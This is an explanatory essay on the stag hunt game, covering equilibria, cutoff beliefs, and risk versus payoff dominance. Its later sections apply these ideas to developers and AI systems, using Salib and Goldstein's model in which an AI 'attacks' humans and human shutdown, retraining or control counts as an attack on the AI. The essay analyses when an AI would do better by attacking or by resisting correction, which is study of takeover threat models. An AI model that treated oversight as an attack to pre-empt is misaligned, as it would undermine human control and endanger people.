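# Which equilibrium wins when humans and advanced AI face a stag hunt

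## The stag hunt and its two stable outcomes

The stag hunt is one of the simplest games in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend partly on what others choose. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to rely on the other or protect themselves. Both do best if they rely on each other. A player who relies on the other and gets no help does worst, while a player who chooses protection gets a middling result without risk. Political scientists have used the game to think about disarmament, and philosophers have used it to think about the social contract. It may also describe AI developers and capable AI systems, if each side would gain from cooperation and neither is sure that the other will do its part.

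### From Rousseau's story to a game

The stag hunt takes its name from a short passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of men sets out to catch a deer, and each knows that he must stay at his post for the hunt to work. If a hare runs past, the man nearest to it chases it without a second thought, and the others lose the deer. Rousseau was describing people at an early stage of society who, on his account, kept commitments only while doing so served their immediate interests and gave no thought even to the next day. His hunter leaves because he is short-sighted, while the hunter in modern game theory can look ahead but leaves because he is not sure that the others will stay.

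Rousseau's account of the hunt leaves several details open. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) asks how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the stag, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, and whether two hunters might both go after the hare. He settles these points by assuming that each hunter can hunt only stag or hare, that the chance of getting a hare does not depend on what anyone else does, that nobody can bring down a stag alone, and that a stag is worth much more than a hare.

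The same structure appears outside hunting. Skyrms finds it in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, finds it in relations between states. A state in this position prefers mutual disarmament most, then being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed while others are armed. Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum that similarly compared outcomes for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, but omitted the possibility that neither would, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis.

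Some writers call the stag hunt an assurance game, a name that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces to the economist Amartya Sen.

### Best responses and equilibria

In Skyrms's version of the game, hunting stag together is worth 4 to each hunter, hunting stag alone is worth 0, and hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. The table below shows these payoffs, with "cooperate" for hunting stag and "defend" for hunting hare. The first number in each cell is the payoff to side A and the second is the payoff to side B.

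| | B cooperates | B defends |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defends** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player's best response is the move with the highest payoff against a given move by the other side. In a stag hunt, the best response is to match the other side's move. Cooperating yields 4 against a cooperator and 0 against a defender, while defending yields 3 against either.

A Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Joint cooperation is an equilibrium because a player who switches to defence drops from 4 to 3. Joint defence is also an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 3 to 0. The two mismatched outcomes are not equilibria. If A cooperates while B defends, A would gain 3 by switching to defence, and B would gain 1 by switching to cooperation.

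Once players reach joint cooperation, it is easy to see why it lasts. Joint defence is harder to explain, because both players would prefer the other equilibrium and may both know it. They stay because a player who switches alone loses by it. This can happen without either player being hostile or irrational. Jervis gives several reasons a hunter might expect a companion to give up his own first choice. The companion might not understand the situation, might give in to impulse when he sees the hare, or might himself distrust another member of the party. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives those who hear it another reason to leave.

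Much of the trouble comes from each player having to choose without seeing the other's choice. If A moves first and B sees the move, B will match it. A can work this out and so cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) concludes that rational players should have no difficulty with the stag hunt in this form. This reasoning requires A to know that B has the payoffs in the table.

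### How much confidence cooperation needs

Because the players choose at the same time, each has to act on a belief about what the other will do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. If A cooperates, A gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. If A defends, A gets 3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defending when 4p is at least 3, that is, when p is at least 3/4.

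This figure is the cutoff belief, p*. Cooperating is the better choice when a player thinks the other side's probability of cooperating is above p*, and the two moves tie when it equals p*. A player who is 80 percent confident that the other side will cooperate expects 3.2 from cooperating and should do so. At 70 percent, the expected payoff from cooperating is 2.8, and the player should defend. Skyrms points out that a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to make either move would also defend, since the expected payoff from cooperating is then only 2.

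The same steps work for other payoffs. Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defending against a cooperator and d for joint defence. In a stag hunt a is the largest of the four and b the smallest. Cooperating is at least as good as defending when

pa + (1 − p)b ≥ pc + (1 − p)d.

Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in (1 − p) on the other gives

p(a − c) ≥ (1 − p)(d − b),

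and solving for p gives the cutoff:

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The two bracketed terms are the deviation losses of the two equilibria. A player who departs alone from joint cooperation loses a − c, and one who departs alone from joint defence loses d − b. In the example these losses are 1 and 3, which again gives 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4.

The cutoff depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces the hunt with a = 2, b = 0 and c = d = 1, then gives another version with a = 100, b = 1 and c = d = 99. Players rank the outcomes identically in both versions, and the two stable outcomes are the same. But the cutoff is 1/2 in the first and 98/99 in the second, where a player who hunts stag risks losing 98 to gain 1. Classifying a real situation as a stag hunt is therefore very little help in predicting whether anyone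 will cooperate.

Jervis used only the ranking of outcomes to list the changes that should make cooperation more likely. Each payoff change on his list lowers p*, as some made-up changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | New cutoff |
|---|---|
| Joint cooperation pays 6 instead of 4 | 1/2 |
| Cooperating alone pays 2 instead of 0 | 1/2 |
| Defending against a cooperator pays 2 instead of 3 | 3/5 |
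| Joint defence pays 2 instead of 3 | 2/3 |

The last item on the list is anything that makes each side expect the other to cooperate, which raises p without changing the cutoff. Jervis thought the most important factor was how much a side loses by cooperating alone. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to take the hare even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. If the payoff for cooperating alone were −20 in the example, the cutoff would be 23/24, or about 96 percent.

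The number of players also matters. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not. Skyrms explains that the problem of trust multiplies when a project needs everyone. Suppose ten hunters face the payoffs in the example, and one missing hunter ruins the hunt. A player who thinks the other nine will decide independently must be about 97 percent sure of each of them for the chance that all nine cooperate to reach 3/4. In a party of a thousand, the player must be about 99.97 percent sure of each of the others.

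### The mixed equilibrium and the two basins

The game has a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise. If each side cooperates with probability 3/4, the other expects 3 from either move, so neither can gain by changing its strategy. Both would cooperate 9 times in 16, both would defend once in 16, and otherwise their moves would not match. They would average 3 each, no better than if both had defended.

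Three-quarters is the chance of the other side cooperating at which a player is indifferent between the two moves, not a forecast of how often people cooperate. An indifferent player has no reason to choose the moves in that proportion rather than any other. The balance is also fragile, since a player who puts the other side's chance of cooperating at 76 percent should cooperate outright, and one who puts it at 74 percent should defend outright. Read as a forecast, the mixed equilibrium would also imply that people cooperate less when the reward for cooperating together rises. If the payoff for joint cooperation goes from 4 to 6, the equilibrium probability of cooperating falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

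Skyrms considers a large population in which moves that do better than average spread, for instance through imitation. If members meet in random pairs and 80 percent of them cooperate, cooperators average 3.2 and defenders 3, so the share of cooperators grows until everyone cooperates. If 70 percent cooperate at the start, cooperators average 2.8, and their share shrinks to zero. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the range of starting points from which play moves towards it. Here the basin of joint defence runs from 0 to 75 percent cooperating and that of joint cooperation from 75 to 100 percent, so the first is three times as large.

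A population deep in the larger basin cannot leave it by this process. When nearly everyone defends, the few who cooperate mostly meet defenders, do badly and disappear. Skyrms's answer to how such a population could get from hunting hare to hunting stag is "you can't!", at least as long as chance plays no part.

### The prisoner's dilemma and chicken

People often call any failure to cooperate a prisoner's dilemma. The example would become that game if defending against a cooperator yielded 5 instead of 3. Defending would then be the better move against a cooperator (5 against 4) as well as against a defender (3 against 0), so joint defence would be the only equilibrium, though both players would still prefer joint cooperation. Trust would no longer help, because the formula for the cutoff gives 3/2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

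If, in addition to that change, joint defence is a disaster, worth −1 instead of 3, the game becomes chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other until one swerves. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the stable outcomes are the two in which one player stands firm and the other gives way.

| Game | a | b | c | d | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defender | Stable outcomes |
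|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Cooperate | Defend | Both cooperate, or both defend |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Defend | Defend | Both defend |
| Chicken | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | Defend | Cooperate | One cooperates and the other defends |

Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, sort such games by two quantities from earlier research. "Fear" is d − b, the loss from cooperating with someone who defends. "Greed" is c − a, the gain from defending against someone who cooperates. They also divide both by the spread of the payoffs, which does not change their signs. Both terms describe payoffs, not emotions, so they can apply to a state or a machine. In the prisoner's dilemma both quantities are positive, and in chicken only greed is. In the stag hunt only fear is positive, so a player certain that the other will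 cooperate has no reason to defend. If cooperating alone had a higher payoff than joint defence, fear would not be positive either, and cooperating would be the best move whatever the other player did.

This difference is why some theorists would rather study cooperation through the stag hunt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that the cooperative outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the "problem" of reaching it has no solution. The stag hunt does have a cooperative equilibrium, along with a second stable outcome that is worse for everyone.

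The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a game has more than one equilibrium, the concept no longer gives an obvious answer about what players should do or will do. Something else has to lead them all to expect the same equilibrium. In the example, joint cooperation has the higher payoff and joint defence carries less risk, and the definition of an equilibrium does not rank either consideration above the other.

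## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economist John Harsanyi thought game theory should use principles of rationality to find a single solution to every game, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. This requires ranking the equilibria when a game has several. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, set out a procedure for doing so based on two standards. Payoff dominance compares the players' payoffs at each equilibrium, and risk dominance compares how risky it is to aim for each.

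### Two ways to rank equilibria

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the running example, joint cooperation is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4 rather than 3. This comparison doesn't include the mismatched outcomes, so joint cooperation would still be payoff-dominant if the payoff for cooperating alone fell from 0 to minus a million.

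Risk dominance depends on the mismatched outcomes because they affect how much each player loses by departing from an equilibrium alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. In the example, each player loses 1 by departing from joint cooperation and 3 by departing from joint defence. The products are 1 and 9, so joint defence is risk-dominant.

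It isn't obvious why anyone would multiply losses together, but the rule has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Write G for a player's loss from leaving joint cooperation (a − c in the earlier notation) and L for the loss from leaving joint defence (d − b). Side A's cutoff belief is then L_A/(G_A + L_A), and B's is L_B/(G_B + L_B). Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, measures the risk of aiming for joint cooperation by adding the two cutoffs. Joint cooperation is risk-dominant if they sum to less than 1:

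L_A/(G_A + L_A) + L_B/(G_B + L_B) < 1.

Moving B's cutoff to the other side gives

L_A/(G_A + L_A) < G_B/(G_B + L_B).

Multiplying out and cancelling the term L_A × G_B, which appears on both sides, leaves

L_A × L_B < G_A × G_B,

which is the product rule.

In a symmetric game both players have the same cutoff, so the cutoffs sum to less than 1 exactly when each is below 1/2. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defend would then cooperate. In the example the cutoffs sum to 1.5, so joint cooperation is not risk-dominant. When the players' payoffs differ, a low cutoff for one player can make up for a high one for the other. Cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.7 sum to 0.9, which makes joint cooperation risk-dominant even though the second player would defend if the first were equally likely to cooperate or defend.

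The product also measures an area in a square with A's confidence in B along one edge and B's confidence in A along the other. In the example, both sides do best to cooperate where both confidences exceed 3/4, which is 1/16 of the square. Both do best to defend where both confidences are below 3/4, which is 9/16 of it. In the rest, one side does best to cooperate and the other to defend.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four axioms, which van Damme sets out for games with two players, two moves and two equilibria of this kind:

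1. Either one equilibrium dominates the other or they tie.
2. They tie if the game is symmetric and each player prefers a different equilibrium.
3. Two games get the same verdict if the players' best responses to every belief are the same in both.
4. If an equilibrium wins or ties, making it more attractive to one player makes it win.

The third axiom means that only the two cutoffs matter. The second means that the equilibria tie when the cutoffs sum to 1, and the fourth determines which equilibrium wins when the sum is above or below 1.

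Payoff dominance violates the third axiom. Suppose that in the example each side receives 2 less whenever the other side cooperates, regardless of its own move. Joint cooperation then gives each side 2, and defending against a cooperator gives 1. The deviation losses are still 1 and 3 and the cutoff is still 3/4, so neither side has any new reason to change its move. Yet joint defence, which still gives each side 3, is now payoff-dominant. Payoff dominance therefore depends partly on benefits that a player's own choice cannot affect, which are relevant to two people deciding together but not to someone deciding alone.

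### The argument for the better equilibrium

The case for payoff dominance has five steps:

1. Both players are rational and know the payoffs, and each knows this about the other.
2. Both get more from joint cooperation than from joint defence, so they have no conflict over which equilibrium to reach.
3. Each can see this, and can see that the other sees it.
4. Rational players do not settle on one equilibrium when another is better for both of them.
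5. Each therefore expects the other to cooperate, and cooperating is the best response.

The first three are part of the game's description, so the argument depends on the fourth. A can infer from the first three that B would like both players to cooperate, but not that B will cooperate. Each player has a reason to cooperate only if they expect the other to.

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, show that the gap remains even when risk is not the problem. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. The high outcome is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, cite earlier evidence that more than 96 percent of players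 manage to coordinate on it. But the usual assumptions of game theory imply only that a player should choose high if they expect the other to choose high. Adding that the high outcome is conspicuous doesn't help, because a conspicuous outcome gives A a reason to act only if A already expects B to act on it too.

Harsanyi and Selten added the missing fourth step as an axiom. Their procedure compares equilibria by payoff and risk, and payoff takes priority when the two conflict, so they chose joint cooperation in the stag hunt. Van Damme describes this as assuming that rational players can rely on collective rationality, and finds the arguments for it "not fully convincing".

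The fourth step is even harder to defend with more than two players. In an example of van Damme's, a third player can end the game at once, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two play on. Those two can then coordinate on an outcome that gives all three players 2, or on one that gives themselves 3 each and the third player nothing. Playing on for 2 each is an equilibrium, and it is better for everyone than stopping. But the third player would be right to worry about letting the game continue, because the other two would then share an interest in taking 3 each.

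### The argument for the safer equilibrium

The argument for risk dominance assumes that A has no evidence about what B will do. A should therefore treat B's two moves as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of indifference. At even odds, A does better to defend. B is in the same position, so B also defends. Each step depends only on one player's own beliefs and payoffs, not on what would be good for the pair.

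The weak step is the assumption that B is equally likely to do either thing. B is also trying to work out what to do, and A can follow B's reasoning. If the argument is sound, A can predict B's choice with certainty, which contradicts the assumption. Gold and Colman make this objection to the same argument in Hi-Lo. The contradiction remains in the stag hunt, although the prediction there would only strengthen the case for defending, since defending is the best response to a player who is certain to defend.

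Harsanyi and Selten used a more careful version. A supposes that B already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and assigns probability z to its being joint cooperation. A cooperates if z is above 3/4. B doesn't know z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so B expects A to cooperate with probability 1/4. A expects the same of B. Because 1/4 is well below the 3/4 cutoff, both plan to defect.

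The tracing procedure, which Harsanyi introduced in 1975, adjusts these starting expectations until the players' plans and expectations agree. It runs through a series of games in which a weight t rises from 0 to 1. In each game, a move's payoff is t times what it would yield against the other side's current plan, plus 1 − t times what it would yield against the starting expectation, so the starting expectations gradually lose their influence. If each side initially gives the other a 1/4 chance of cooperating, both plan to defend from the outset and neither has a reason to switch as t rises.

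When the two sides start with different expectations, their plans can change during the procedure. Suppose A is 90 percent sure that B will cooperate, while B is only 50 percent sure that A will. At first, A plans to cooperate and B plans to defend. As t rises, each side's payoff depends more on the other's actual plan, and A switches to defending at t = 1/6. B would not have switched to cooperating until t = 1/2, so the procedure ends in joint defence. But if A starts out certain that B will cooperate and B is 72 percent sure that A will, B switches first and both end up cooperating.

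Tracing can therefore lead to either equilibrium, depending on where it starts. Harsanyi and Selten get their starting point for risk dominance by treating all values of z as equally likely. That may be reasonable for players who know nothing about each other beyond the payoffs, but a player who knows more has no obvious reason to start there.

### Why Harsanyi changed his view

The 1988 book contains the main objection to its ranking. The game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that players could not make the better equilibrium safe by agreeing to it beforehand. In his version of the stag hunt, joint cooperation gives each player 9 and joint defence gives each 7. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defender gets 8. A player who intends to defend therefore gets 8 instead of 7 if the other cooperates, so players would propose cooperation whether or not they intended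 to cooperate. The proposal gives no information about what the proposer will do.

Harsanyi and Selten accepted the point in a postscript. They wrote that players could not generally be expected to reach the better equilibrium "unless, from the very beginning, payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept" they use. Anyone who thought payoff dominance essential to rationality would have to include it explicitly in that concept.

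In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) stopped using payoff comparisons between equilibria. The new theory estimates how probable each equilibrium is from how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and the most probable equilibrium is the solution. According to van Damme, the theory looks for the least risky equilibrium by comparing all of them at once, whereas the 1988 theory compared them in pairs.

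Gold and Colman report that Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi. Pulford and colleagues say Harsanyi changed his mind because he recognized that the payoff-dominance principle gives no reason for choosing anything. The two accounts fit together because, if even an agreement to cooperate gives A no grounds for expecting B to cooperate, an axiom that rational players will cooperate describes the result without explaining it.

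Aumann's argument shows only that a certain kind of talk cannot create trust where there was none. Players might have other grounds for trust, so the argument doesn't show that rational players must defend. It also relies on defenders gaining when the other side cooperates. In the running example, a defender gets 3 either way and so gains nothing by misleading anyone.

### Reasoning as a team

A second defence of payoff dominance is the theory of team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed separately, as Gold notes in a handbook chapter on the subject. In standard game theory, a player asks what they should do, given what they expect the other to do. A team reasoner asks what "we" should do, finds the combination of moves that is best for the group, and does their own part in it. In the stag hunt, that means cooperating. If it is common knowledge that both players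 reason this way, neither has to predict the other's move before choosing, so the argument for payoff dominance is no longer circular.

Caring about the other player isn't enough to get this result. Suppose each side in the running example values the other's payoff as much as its own, so that each outcome is worth the average of the two payoffs. Joint cooperation is still worth 4 and joint defence 3, and a mismatch is worth 1.5. The cutoff falls from 3/4 to 3/8, which makes joint cooperation risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. But joint defence is still an equilibrium, because if one player switched to cooperation alone, the value to both would fall from 3 to 1.5. Gold and Colman conclude that team reasoning requires a change of agent, from the individual to the group, as well as a change of preferences.

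Bacharach allowed for doubt about whether the other player is a team reasoner, and wrote ω (omega) for the probability that a given player is one. In the running example, suppose that the pair's payoff is the sum of the individual payoffs and that anyone who is not a team reasoner defends. If team reasoners cooperate, the pair gets 8 when both players are team reasoners, 3 when only one is, and 6 when neither is. If team reasoners defend, the pair always gets 6. Cooperating therefore gains 2 with probability ω² and loses 3 with probability 2ω(1 − ω), which is worthwhile only if ω is at least 3/4, the same cutoff as for individual reasoners. A team reasoner must therefore be as confident that the other player is a team reasoner as an individual reasoner must be that the other player will cooperate.

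In Sugden's stricter version, a player reasons as a team member only when assured that the others will too. A public announcement or an established convention might provide that assurance.

Another question is why anyone should identify with the group. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought a theory of rational choice should answer it, and pointed out that individuals can see that a group can bring about outcomes they prefer. Gold and Colman doubt that this can work as an argument about effective means to an end. Ends belong to some agent, so we have to decide whether that agent is the individual or the group before we can ask what serves its ends. Bacharach treated group identification as a psychological process, while Sugden treated it as a choice that rationality permits but does not require. Gold and Colman think any convincing case for it is more likely to come from morality.

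Pulford and colleagues object that team reasoning gives up a basic assumption of game theory, that players choose what is best by their individual preferences. A defender of team reasoning could accept this and reply that the assumption causes the trouble in Hi-Lo. But the theory applies only once players regard themselves as a team, and a developer and an AI system that are unsure of each other could not take that for granted.

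### When cooperating alone is a catastrophe

The two sides may also have very different amounts at stake. Suppose A is a developer, B is an AI system, and a developer who cooperates alone loses 96 instead of getting 0, with all other payoffs unchanged. The developer's loss from being the only one to leave joint defence is now 99, so the cutoff rises from 0.75 to 99/(1 + 99), or 0.99. A developer who is 95 percent sure that the system will cooperate should still defend, because cooperating has an expected payoff of −1 and defending has a payoff of 3.

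The system's own cutoff is still 0.75, but the developer it faces now has much more reason to defend. On Harsanyi and Selten's starting assumption, the system should expect the developer to cooperate with probability 1/100, down from 1/4. The two cutoffs sum to 1.74, and the products of the deviation losses are 1 for joint cooperation and 297 for joint defence. Joint cooperation is still payoff-dominant, by 4 to 3 as before.

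The most doubt a player can tolerate is 1 minus the cutoff, or G/(G + L). As L grows with G fixed, this shrinks towards zero. The table shows the effect on the developer and the payoff from joint cooperation needed to bring the cutoff back down to 1/2.

| Payoff for cooperating alone | Cutoff when joint cooperation pays 4 | Joint payoff needed for a cutoff of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 6 |
| −6 | 0.9 | 12 |
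| −96 | 0.99 | 102 |
| −996 | 0.999 | 1,002 |
| −9,996 | 0.9999 | 10,002 |

A big enough gain can offset any particular loss, but the gain has to grow in proportion to the loss. If the possible loss grows without limit while the gain stays fixed, the cutoff approaches 1, and a developer would need to be virtually certain of the system before relying on it.

The payoff changes that Jervis listed would help here too, but by very different amounts. A safeguard that capped the loss, so that the payoff from cooperating alone was −6 instead of −96, would lower the developer's cutoff to 0.9. Raising the payoff from joint cooperation from 4 to 14 would have the same effect. Halving L changes the cutoff as much as doubling G, but only a cap protects against a loss that turns out to be larger than expected.

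The remaining remedy is to lower the developer's payoffs for defending. If both fell from 3 to 0, the cutoff would be 0.96. Nearly all of this effect comes from the payoff for defending against a cooperator, since lowering it alone would reduce the cutoff to about 0.961. Lowering only the payoff for joint defence would leave the cutoff at about 0.990, and would make the developer worse off if both sides defended anyway.

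A remedy can lower the developer's cutoff without making joint cooperation risk-dominant. A cap that restored the payoff for cooperating alone to 0 would only return the two sides to the original example, where the products favour joint defence by 9 to 1. If the payoff for joint cooperation then rose from 4 to 7 for both sides, the products would favour cooperation by 16 to 9, and each side's cutoff would be about 0.43. Making joint cooperation risk-dominant by changing only the system's payoffs would be much harder, because with the developer's cutoff at 0.99, the system's would have to fall below 0.01.

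### The limits of risk dominance

The equivalence between losses, cutoffs and areas holds only in games with two players and two moves. In larger games, van Damme explains, risk dominance can be circular, with one equilibrium dominating a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Different ways of measuring risk can also disagree. Suppose each of n players gets 1 if everyone cooperates, 0 for cooperating when anyone else does not, and x for not cooperating. Harsanyi and Selten assume that each player expects any other to cooperate with probability 1 − x, so joint cooperation is risk-dominant if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than x. With four players and x at 0.3, joint cooperation is risk-dominant, because (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is 0.343. But under a theory based on slight uncertainty about the payoffs, players should cooperate only if x is below 1/n, which is 0.25 here, so they should not cooperate.

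A theory of how games are solved is consistent if, when some players are committed to their part of a game's solution, the remaining players' parts are a solution of the game that is left. Henk Norde and colleagues proved, as van Damme also reports, that if a consistent theory always gives an answer and has a lone decision-maker choose the option with the highest payoff, it must accept every Nash equilibrium. Any theory that picks a single equilibrium, including one based on payoff dominance, therefore has to give up one of these three properties.

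Even in the two-player game, risk dominance compares equilibria but doesn't explain how players form their beliefs. In the catastrophic example, joint defence is risk-dominant, but a developer with good evidence that a system is 99.5 percent likely to cooperate should still cooperate, because the expected payoff is 3.5, against 3 for defending. In a game with a cutoff of 0.4, joint cooperation is risk-dominant, but a player whose evidence puts the other's chance of cooperating at 0.3 should defend. Past conduct, test results and shared customs can change a player's beliefs without changing the deviation losses.

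Predicting behaviour from risk dominance requires a further reason to think that players' beliefs will lead them to the safer equilibrium. Game theorists have since derived this outcome without assuming that players start out thinking the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Some derivations assume that players have slightly inaccurate information about the payoffs, and others assume that players in a large population rarely make mistakes when choosing, but sometimes do.

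## Whether developers and AI systems are in a stag hunt

Payoff dominance and risk dominance matter only when a game has more than one equilibrium, and the game between developers and a capable AI system may have just one. In a stag hunt, peace and war are both stable. But if either side would do better by attacking a peaceful opponent than by leaving it alone, peace is not stable, however much the two trust each other. War is not stable if the AI would never fight back.

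### A model in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, present what they believe is the first formal model of competition between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They consider AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that partly differ from people's, and have "moderate power". People can't reliably control such a system, and it can't reliably overpower them.

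The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs", much as theorists of war often treat a country as one player. Each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its own goals, including shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that keeps people from pursuing theirs. Salib and Goldstein expect each side to aim for permanent victory, because a half-measure would invite reprisal. An AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to shut it down would still have to deal with everyone else. A side that ignores the other pursues its own goals. Ignoring corresponds to cooperating in the stag hunt, and attacking corresponds to defending, although it includes striking first.

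Salib and Goldstein call this setting the "state of nature" because the law now gives AI systems neither rights nor duties. A company may alter or delete an AI that it owns, and the courts and police would back the company. They assign these payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

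The numbers reflect four assumptions:

1. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used.
2. Attacks are costly, because they use up weapons, cause collateral damage and risk a counterattack.
3. It is better to attack than to be attacked and have to defend.
4. Two attacks destroy more than one.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5000 instead of 3000, and attacking an attacker yields 1000 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, though each would get 3000 if neither attacked.

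The four assumptions alone don't imply a dilemma. They would all still hold if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 2500, but each side would then prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the state of nature could instead be a stag hunt or a game of chicken. It would be chicken if a war between two attackers were so destructive that each side would rather submit than fight back.

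They give two reasons for choosing the prisoner's dilemma. It fits many situations without law or government, and it is the hardest of these games to escape, so it calls for the strongest remedies. The second is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about the payoffs. Assuming the hardest game could also lead people to dismiss remedies that would work in a stag hunt. For example, convincing an AI that humans will leave it alone could be enough to secure peace in a stag hunt, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where the AI would attack anyway.

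### The payoffs that make it a stag hunt

Humans and AI are in a stag hunt if three things are true of each side:

- It gets more from peace than from attacking a peaceful opponent (a > c).
- It gets more from peace than from mutual attack (a > d).
- If the other side attacks, it does better by attacking too (d > b).

Each side must also have to choose before it sees what the other has done.

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs meet all of these conditions except a > c. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded less than 3000, the game would be a stag hunt, but peace might still be very hard to reach. At 2900, a side that attacked a peaceful opponent would get only 100 less than if it had stayed peaceful, while a side that stayed peaceful against an attacker would get 1000 less than if it had attacked. Each side would therefore have to be about 91 percent sure (1000/1100) that the other would be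 peaceful before leaving it alone. For peace to be risk-dominant, the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent would have to fall below 2000.

A side's gain from attacking first depends on how much the first strike improves its chance of winning and how much the war destroys. Elsewhere in the article, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war over a fixed stock of resources. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys 20 percent of the stock. Fighting would then give each side 40 percent of the original stock on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

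To extend their example to surprise attacks, suppose that peace gives each side half the resources, any war destroys 20 percent of them, and the loser gets nothing. Each side still has an even chance of winning if both attack, but a side that attacks alone has a higher chance.

| Attacker's chance of winning against a peaceful side | Attacker expects | Peaceful side expects | Game | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
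| 55% | 44 | 36 | Stag hunt | 0.4 |
| 60% | 48 | 32 | Stag hunt | 0.8 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |

A modest advantage from striking first is enough to change the game. Peace stops being risk-dominant when the attacker's chance of winning reaches about 56 percent, and it stops being an equilibrium above 62.5 percent. If the attacker's chance were 80 percent, no division of the resources would sustain peace, because each side would need at least 64 percent of the total to prefer it. More destructive wars make peace easier to sustain. If war destroyed half of the resources, even a side certain to win by striking first would gain nothing compared with peace, and peace would be risk-dominant as long as the attacker's chance of winning was below 75 percent.

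The two sides may fail to agree on a division even when one would satisfy both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a bargaining model to argue that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI. People struggle to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. In the model, disagreement about who would win can lead to war even though both sides would lose less by settling.

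### How economic dependence changes the game

An attack is also less rewarding if the attacker depends on its victim. Suppose that an AI manages supply chains and electricity grids, while people still run the power plants and data centres. The payoffs might be:

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3500, 3500 | 0, 4000 |
| **Humans attack** | 3000, 0 | 500, 500 |

Humans now have the preferences of a stag hunter. They get 3500 if they leave a peaceful AI alone and 3000 if they attack it. But the AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, since it gets 4000 instead of 3500 if they are peaceful and 500 instead of 0 if they attack. Humans can work this out, so they attack too, and mutual attack is the only equilibrium. They attack because they correctly expect the AI to attack, not because they are too suspicious, and reassuring them would only make them easier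 to defeat.

Now suppose the dependence is greater. The AI needs human workers to maintain and expand its data centres, and the human economy relies on the AI for much of its output.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 4000, 4000 | 0, 3000 |
| **Humans attack** | 2000, 0 | 500, 500 |

This is a stag hunt because each side prefers peace with a peaceful opponent but would rather attack than be caught off guard. The AI now prefers peace mainly because its payoff from attacking peaceful humans has fallen from 4000 to 3000. That change alone would have been enough, since peace was already worth 3500 to the AI. If the payoff from peace had risen to 4000 but the payoff from attacking had stayed at 4000, the AI would have had no reason to prefer peace.

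Humans lose 2000 if they alone depart from peace and 500 if they alone depart from mutual attack, so their cutoff belief is 500/(2000 + 500), or 0.2. The AI's losses are 1000 and 500, so its cutoff is 500/(1000 + 500), or 1/3. The product of the two sides' losses is 2,000,000 for peace and 250,000 for mutual attack. The larger product makes peace risk-dominant. Peace is also payoff-dominant, so both of Harsanyi and Selten's standards select it.

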